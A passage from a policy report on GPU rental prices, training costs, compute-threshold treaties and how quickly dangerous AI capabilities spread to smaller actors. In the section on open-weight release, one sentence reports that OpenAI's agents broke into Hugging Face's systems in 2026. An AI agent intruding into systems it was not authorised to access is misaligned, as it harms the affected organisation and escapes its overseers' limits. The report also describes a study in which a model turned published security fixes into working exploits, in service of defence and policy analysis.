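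If the slower rate had applied since January 2022, a university group could afford a GPT-4-level run in the spring of 2027, seven months later than in the baseline, and an individual could afford one in the spring of 2029, ten months later. The 45 months is a rough figure because it comes from comparing one company's offer with a market index.

The costs given earlier for recent models assumed $2 per H100-hour. At $2.74, gpt-oss-20b's 210,000 hours would cost about $575,000 instead of $420,000. That delays the dates counted from that model by about three months.

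### Why rents rose in 2026

Before late 2025, most of the industry expected H100 rents to keep falling as newer chips arrived. Rents rose instead, which SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes mainly to demand from coding agents, image and video generators, and people running open-weight models. Customers already renting chips on demand would not give them up.

A shortage of memory chips also held back supply. In early 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were heading towards four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost of the parts, and some companies delayed or dropped plans to install chips to rent out.

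Rent for the newer B200 followed the same pattern. It fell from about $3.20 an hour in early 2025 to $2.80 later, according to TrendForce's *Why GPU Rental Prices Keep Falling*. Tunguz (2026) reported in April that it had risen from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months.

Prices began to ease at the end of 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. Contract prices for two of Nvidia's best chips, the B300 and GB300, fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts, according to SemiAnalysis data in 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). For most of the year, large buyers had taken nearly all new chips on contracts of up to five years. More capacity is due in 2027 on contracts of one to three years, and new American export rules have put some chips once rented to foreign customers back on the market.

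The fall in prices may help small buyers most. Elon Musk says that prices are falling for groups of fewer than 5,000 chips without fast links between them, while large, tightly linked clusters are getting more expensive. The investor Gavin Baker says in EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) that companies looking for 1,024 or more chips can't find enough even at a premium. Both men have a stake in this market, Musk because his company SpaceX rents out computing and is looking for more, and Baker as an early investor in Nvidia.

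If they are right, a firm that copied Ai2's schedule for Olmo 3, which used 1,024 H100s for 56 days, would be looking for chips in the part of the market where they are scarcest. A firm could match the computation used to train gpt-oss-20b with 256 H100s in about 34 days. Individuals and university groups need far fewer chips than that.

### Whether newer chips are cheaper to rent

A buyer can escape a high H100 rent only if newer chips do more work for the money. At Akash Network's on-demand prices for August 2026, most of them did not:

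| Chip | Rent per hour | Peak 16-bit speed (H100 = 1) | Rent per operation (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.38 | 1 | 1 |
| H200 | $4.47 | 1 | 1.32 |
| B200 | $6.22 | 2.3 | 0.81 |
| B300 | $7.98 | 2.3 | 1.04 |

The B200 costs 19% less per operation than the H100, while the H200 and B300 cost more. Those two have more memory, though, which is worth paying for if a model does not fit on the cheaper chips.

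Large buyers get more from the new generation. The GB200 is a version of the B200 that Nvidia sells in racks of 72 linked chips. SemiAnalysis puts its full cost, including networking and storage, at 1.6 to 1.7 times that of an H100. It is about 2.5 times as fast, so it does roughly 50% more work per dollar. But one rack costs $3.9 million fully installed, which is more than the budget assumed for a mid-size firm.

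### From the listed price to the cost of a run

A small buyer's bill depends heavily on which company rents out the chips. In October 2026, IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) listed H100s from $1.49 an hour on the marketplace Vast.ai to $6.98 on Microsoft's Azure. Amazon charged $47.76 an hour for a prepaid block of eight. An individual with $10,000 could rent that block for under nine days, or eight chips at Vast.ai's lowest price for 35 days, if eight linked chips were available there at that price. The difference equals about four years of hardware progress at the baseline rate.

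Contracts are cheaper than on-demand rental but too large for many small buyers. Renting one machine with eight H100s for a year at March's price of $2.35 per GPU-hour costs about $165,000, well over a university group's $100,000 budget, and the supplier typically wants a quarter of the total in advance. Tunguz reports that the cloud company CoreWeave lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three that spring. SemiAnalysis found that some large suppliers no longer rented out single machines, and that half of the suppliers it asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none available.

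Short rentals have also been cheap at times. In August 2024, according to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*, small groups of H100s rented for $1 to $2 an hour per chip for days or weeks. Setting up and running each chip cost its owner at least $50,000, or $1.43 an hour if customers rented it constantly for four years, so some owners were renting at a loss. Hobbyists and doctoral students with no deadline can wait for prices like these, unlike a company that needs the model this quarter.

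Buying makes sense only for a group that will keep its chips busy. SemiAnalysis gives a full cost of $250,000 for an eight-H100 server at a large cloud company, or about $31,000 per chip. Renting a chip at $2.74 an hour would cost that much after 16 months of constant use, and an owner must also pay for electricity and maintenance. A university department with many projects might use a server enough to justify buying it, but a single run would not.

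Cost also depends on the share of peak speed that the run achieves. The usual assumption is 35%, but EngGPT2's pretraining averaged 21%. At that rate, every operation costs 1.7 times as much, which delays an affordability date by nearly five months.

Failures also waste time. In examples for large clusters, SemiAnalysis calculates that a breakdown every three to five hours would reduce useful work by 13.5% to 28%. This mostly affects states and firms, since a machine with eight chips has far fewer parts that can fail.

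Lower precision can reduce the cost further. An H100 does twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but some steps need the longer numbers and others are limited by how fast data arrives from memory. In nanochat, 8-bit arithmetic cut training time by only 4%. Newer chips also handle 4-bit numbers, which the H100 does not support directly. By Epoch AI's figures, the GB300 has about a third more performance per dollar than the GB200, but that advantage comes from faster 4-bit arithmetic, so it doesn't help someone who trains in 8 or 16 bits.

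### Physical and economic limits

In the analysis that Scharre cites, GPU progress ends between 2027 and 2035 because transistors can't shrink below the size of an atom. Sales data up to the end of 2025 show no slowdown. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, which Nvidia launched in 2016. Cost-effectiveness therefore doubled about every 1.7 years over nine years, the same pace as in 2023 to 2025. This doesn't refute the analysis, because 2027 is still ahead.

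Price-performance could stop improving before chips reach physical limits. Akash Network cites reports that Nvidia will charge about 17% more for systems shipping from early 2027. It also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that a rack of Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, will cost $7.8 million, compared with $4 million for a GB300 rack. The new rack would have to do almost twice as much work to match the old one's price-performance. Akash Network is a marketplace for existing chips, so it gains if buyers expect new ones to be expensive, but the memory shortage behind much of the increase is well documented. Epoch AI's series ends before 2026, so it misses most of the shortage.

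### If hardware stops improving

Suppose that the price of an operation had not fallen at all since January 2022. The cost of a GPT-4-level run would then fall 2.7-fold a year instead of 3.7-fold:

| Actor | Baseline | No hardware progress | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-size firm | February 2024 | November 2024 | 9 months |
| University group | September 2026 | April 2028 | 19 months |
| Individual | June 2028 | August 2030 | 26 months |

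Counting from August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, the individual's date without hardware progress is March 2031.

Hardware improved after 2022, so a real stall would cause a shorter delay than this. If the price of an operation fell at the slower rental rate until October 2026 and then stopped falling, an individual could afford the run in September 2029.

A stall in hardware progress matters more when algorithms improve slowly. If the computation needed falls ninefold a year, as Scher found for scores near GPT-4's, a lack of hardware progress since 2022 delays the individual by only six months. If it falls 1.57-fold a year, the rate Patel and Han measured for public data and designs in small runs, the same stall moves the individual's date from November 2032 to November 2040. Cheaper chips therefore matter most to people who have to rely on published methods and data.

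## How falling costs change the number of actors able to build a dangerous model

The number of actors a rule on dangerous models would have to cover depends on when each budget becomes large enough to train one, how many actors have that budget, and how many of them would go ahead. Far fewer may go ahead than could afford to. Cottier guessed that thousands of companies could have paid to retrain GPT-3 by 2022, when only about ten developers had trained a similar model.

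The dates so far are for GPT-4's level. Abilities that worry regulators more, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, may first appear in a newer and more expensive model. The same formula gives the wait before others can afford to copy it. Suppose the final run of the first such model costs $500 million:

| Actor | Budget | Wait at the baseline rate | Wait if the computation needed falls 20-fold a year |
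|---|---|---|---|
| State | $50 million | 21 months | 8 months |
| Mid-size firm | $3 million | 46 months | 18 months |
| University group | $100,000 | 77 months | 31 months |
| Individual | $10,000 | 98 months | 39 months |

The last column uses the rate that Aaron Scher of MIRI expected for a single year, so it is least reliable for the longest waits.

### Who reaches a dangerous ability first

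Pilz and colleagues argue that the largest investors will usually discover a dangerous ability before anyone else. By the time the access effect lets a smaller AI company build a model with some ability X, the performance effect has let the largest investors build one with a stronger ability, Y.

This argument holds every budget constant. It probably understates the largest developers' lead, because they keep raising their spending and withhold some of their best methods.

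Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time between the first discovery of an ability and its spread a "critical period". During this period, the leading developers can warn governments and use their better models to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. These developers can also run many more copies of a model than a small attacker can. Governments can restrict other things an attacker needs, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

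This head start is useful only if the developer notices the ability. Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous abilities may be discovered only after a model is in wide use. Others may not need a large model. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. At the $160,000 per 10²³ FLOP assumed earlier, that much computation costs about $160. If a specialised biological model of that size were dangerous, all four classes of actor could already afford to train it, and the main obstacles would be data and expertise.

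### When a head start is not enough

A better model doesn't help defenders much if attacking is inherently easier than defending. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, someone designs a toxic agent with a fairly weak protein model, and even a much stronger model might not find a cure.

Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Delivering updates faster would probably help more than giving defenders a stronger model. A stronger model might find more flaws, but publishing each fix would still show attackers where to look.

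Defence also becomes harder when the attacker's models are nearly as capable as the defender's. An authoritarian state can train models much closer to the frontier than an individual can, and leading developers narrow the gap if they slow down for safety. If the most capable models are hard to control, using them for defence is risky, and falling costs still make it more likely that someone will eventually build one.

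Even a technically sound defence may need money and legal permission. Companies may have little commercial reason to build it, so Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments pay them to. An automated system that defends computer networks needs access to sensitive systems, and a system that protects people from manipulation might have to read their private messages.

### Whether cheap models catch up

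The case for defence assumes that the leaders stay well ahead. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that their advantage will shrink. They compare a developer who spends $1,000 on a model every year with one who starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. They use a simpler form of DeepMind's loss formula, which depends only on effective compute *C*, the computation used multiplied by the gains from better methods:

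L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year and the cheap model's only 3.9-fold, so the leader pulls ahead at first. But as the leader's loss approaches the minimum of 1.7, it can fall little further, and the cheap model catches up.

With these figures, the gap in loss peaks at 0.20 after 3.3 years and falls to 0.09 after ten, when the leader's run costs about $340 million. After 20 years the gap is 0.01, but by then the leader's run would cost more than $100 trillion. Spending growth would have to slow long before then, which would make the gap even smaller.

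Models with a small difference in loss can still differ greatly in ability. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a model must learn the rules of arithmetic to predict the few tokens that involve it. They are also unsure whether their argument holds for models that learn by trial and error or from text written by other models, as most new models do. Their evidence is mixed. Models that were cheap to use had nearly caught up with the best on MMLU-Pro, but when the researchers used parameter count as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing.

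A year later, the same researchers narrowed the claim in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They prove that the gap eventually disappears on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. On most measures without a maximum, the leader keeps an advantage. For example, a cheap model's success rate on one-hour programming tasks will approach the leader's, while the leader continues to complete much longer tasks. In chess, a budget smartphone can now beat a world champion, but a stronger program can still beat the smartphone.

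The distinction matters for safety because some harms require only a fixed level of ability. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through making a pathogen, further improvement may add little to the danger, and developers with small budgets will eventually reach that level too. Other harms depend on how many targets an attacker can hit or how quickly the attacker adapts to a defender, and in these cases the largest spender may keep an advantage indefinitely. Pilz and colleagues' hope for defence therefore fits contests such as cyberattacks better than dangers that require only a fixed level of knowledge.

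### Limits on training compute

Governments could try to limit how many actors can build a dangerous model by capping the computation anyone may use for training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

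At the price used above, a run at the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP costs $16,000, and a run at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP costs $1.6 million. An individual's $10,000 run would need no approval, but a university group's $100,000 run would. A mid-size firm could no longer spend its whole $3 million on one run, and DeepSeek could not have legally trained V3, because both runs would exceed the limit.

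A fixed limit on computation permits more capable models as methods improve. At the baseline rate of algorithmic progress, the treaty's members would have to lower the limit tenfold every 28 months to keep permitted ability constant. If the computation needed fell 20-fold a year, they would have to do so every nine months. Without such cuts, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take only 10²² within five years at the slower rate, or 18 months at the faster one, and nobody would monitor the training run.

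The draft treaty therefore lets its members change the limits and also restricts research into better training methods. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also proposes letting an international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms.

Lower training limits would be hard to enforce on small groups. The draft treaty allows up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside monitored facilities. At 35% utilisation, those chips could perform 10²² FLOP in three weeks and 1.7 × 10²³ in a year. Inspectors of large facilities would not see such a run, so finding it would depend on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. A much lower chip limit would also cover ordinary university machines, which often have eight chips.

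Falling costs also give regulators a reason to raise a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that more small organisations cross a fixed threshold as computation gets cheaper, which makes oversight more expensive. They recommend using training compute only as a first filter to choose models for closer testing, because it is easy to measure but a crude guide to risk.

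Scharre takes a middle view, that limits on computing slow the spread of an ability but don't stop it. The earlier calculation for actors limited to 2020 chips fits this view, since every class of actor could still afford a GPT-4-level run, but later. Fogelson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about abilities that have a maximum level, as long as the restricted actor's chips and methods keep improving. How much the delay helps then depends on how defenders use it.

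### How many models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will have exceeded this threshold by the end of 2028, with a median of 165.

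The forecast starts with the world's total AI computation, which it projects to grow about 4.1-fold a year. It allocates 40% of that total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. It then divides this training computation among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest typically used about 90% of it. Because the size of the largest model is a major uncertainty, the forecast repeats the calculation 1,000 times, varying that model's share of the training total between 5% and 50%.

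| End of year | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | 18–27 |
| 2025 | 45 | 32–64 |
| 2026 | 77 | 51–119 |
| 2027 | 117 | 76–201 |
| 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |

Their method reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023 within its 90% intervals, but this was an easy test because they had used data from those years to build it. Their data leave out many less prominent models, so the median is more likely to be too low than too high.

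Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the line by about mid-2025. That count is almost exactly halfway between the median forecasts for the ends of 2024 and 2025. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models were also above the line, and if all of them were, the count had passed the median forecast for the end of 2025. The list stops too early to test the forecast for 2026.

The 33 models came from only 12 companies, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. At the same ratio, 165 models in 2028 would come from 60 developers. The actual number of developers is likely to be lower, because the model count is cumulative and established companies keep adding to it.

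A threshold that rises with the frontier would cover a steadier number of models than a fixed one. Kumar and Manning expect about 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest model to date, with no clear growth through 2028. Such a threshold would suit a regulator who wants to watch the developers most likely to discover a new danger, but it would not cover everyone who later reproduces that danger.

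Even the fixed European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP misses cheap reproductions such as gpt-oss-20b, which took about a fortieth of that compute. A count of models above the threshold therefore mostly measures how many large training runs developers pay for, not how many actors could match an ability that once needed such a run.

### When a download replaces a training run

In their calculation, Pilz and colleagues assume that actors can use only the models they train themselves. But anyone can download an open-weight model, and the best ones are only months behind the best closed models. On 3 December 2026, Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis to estimate the lag at about three months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of the year.

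*How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, so the private tests may better measure its real ability.

For cyberattacks, Epoch AI estimated in October a lag of six to seven months behind the leading models. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a lag of four to seven months for an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for older models. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. That is compatible with AISI's finding, because a model can match what the leaders could do half a year ago and still be well behind them now.

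These lags are far shorter than the waits to afford training. At the baseline rate, a mid-size firm would wait almost four years before it could afford to copy a $500 million model, but it may be able to download an equivalent within a year. Individuals have been able to download gpt-oss-20b since August 2025, nearly three years before the baseline date for training a GPT-4-level model. For an ability that a developer has already released, access begins when the model can be downloaded, and the number of people who can use it depends on the cost of running the model.

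Training cost matters again when developers withhold a model's weights or remove a dangerous ability before releasing them. If the weights are released with the ability removed, an attacker might be able to restore it without training a whole new model. Heim and Koessler report that fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, usually takes about 1% as much computation as the main run and took 14% in the largest case they knew of. At those rates, fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b would cost roughly $4,000 to $59,000. An individual could afford the low end of that range, and a university group could afford the high end. The attacker would also need suitable data, and restoring an ability could cost more if the model had never learned the underlying knowledge.

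People disagree about whether open release helps attackers or defenders more. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

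Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall every copy. Pilz and colleagues therefore want developers of the most advanced models to give the weights only to responsible researchers. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that governments may have to regulate data, algorithms and research as well as computing. Current policy is narrower. The White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of some closed frontier models, but The Next Web reported in August 2026 that it did not yet appear to cover open ones.
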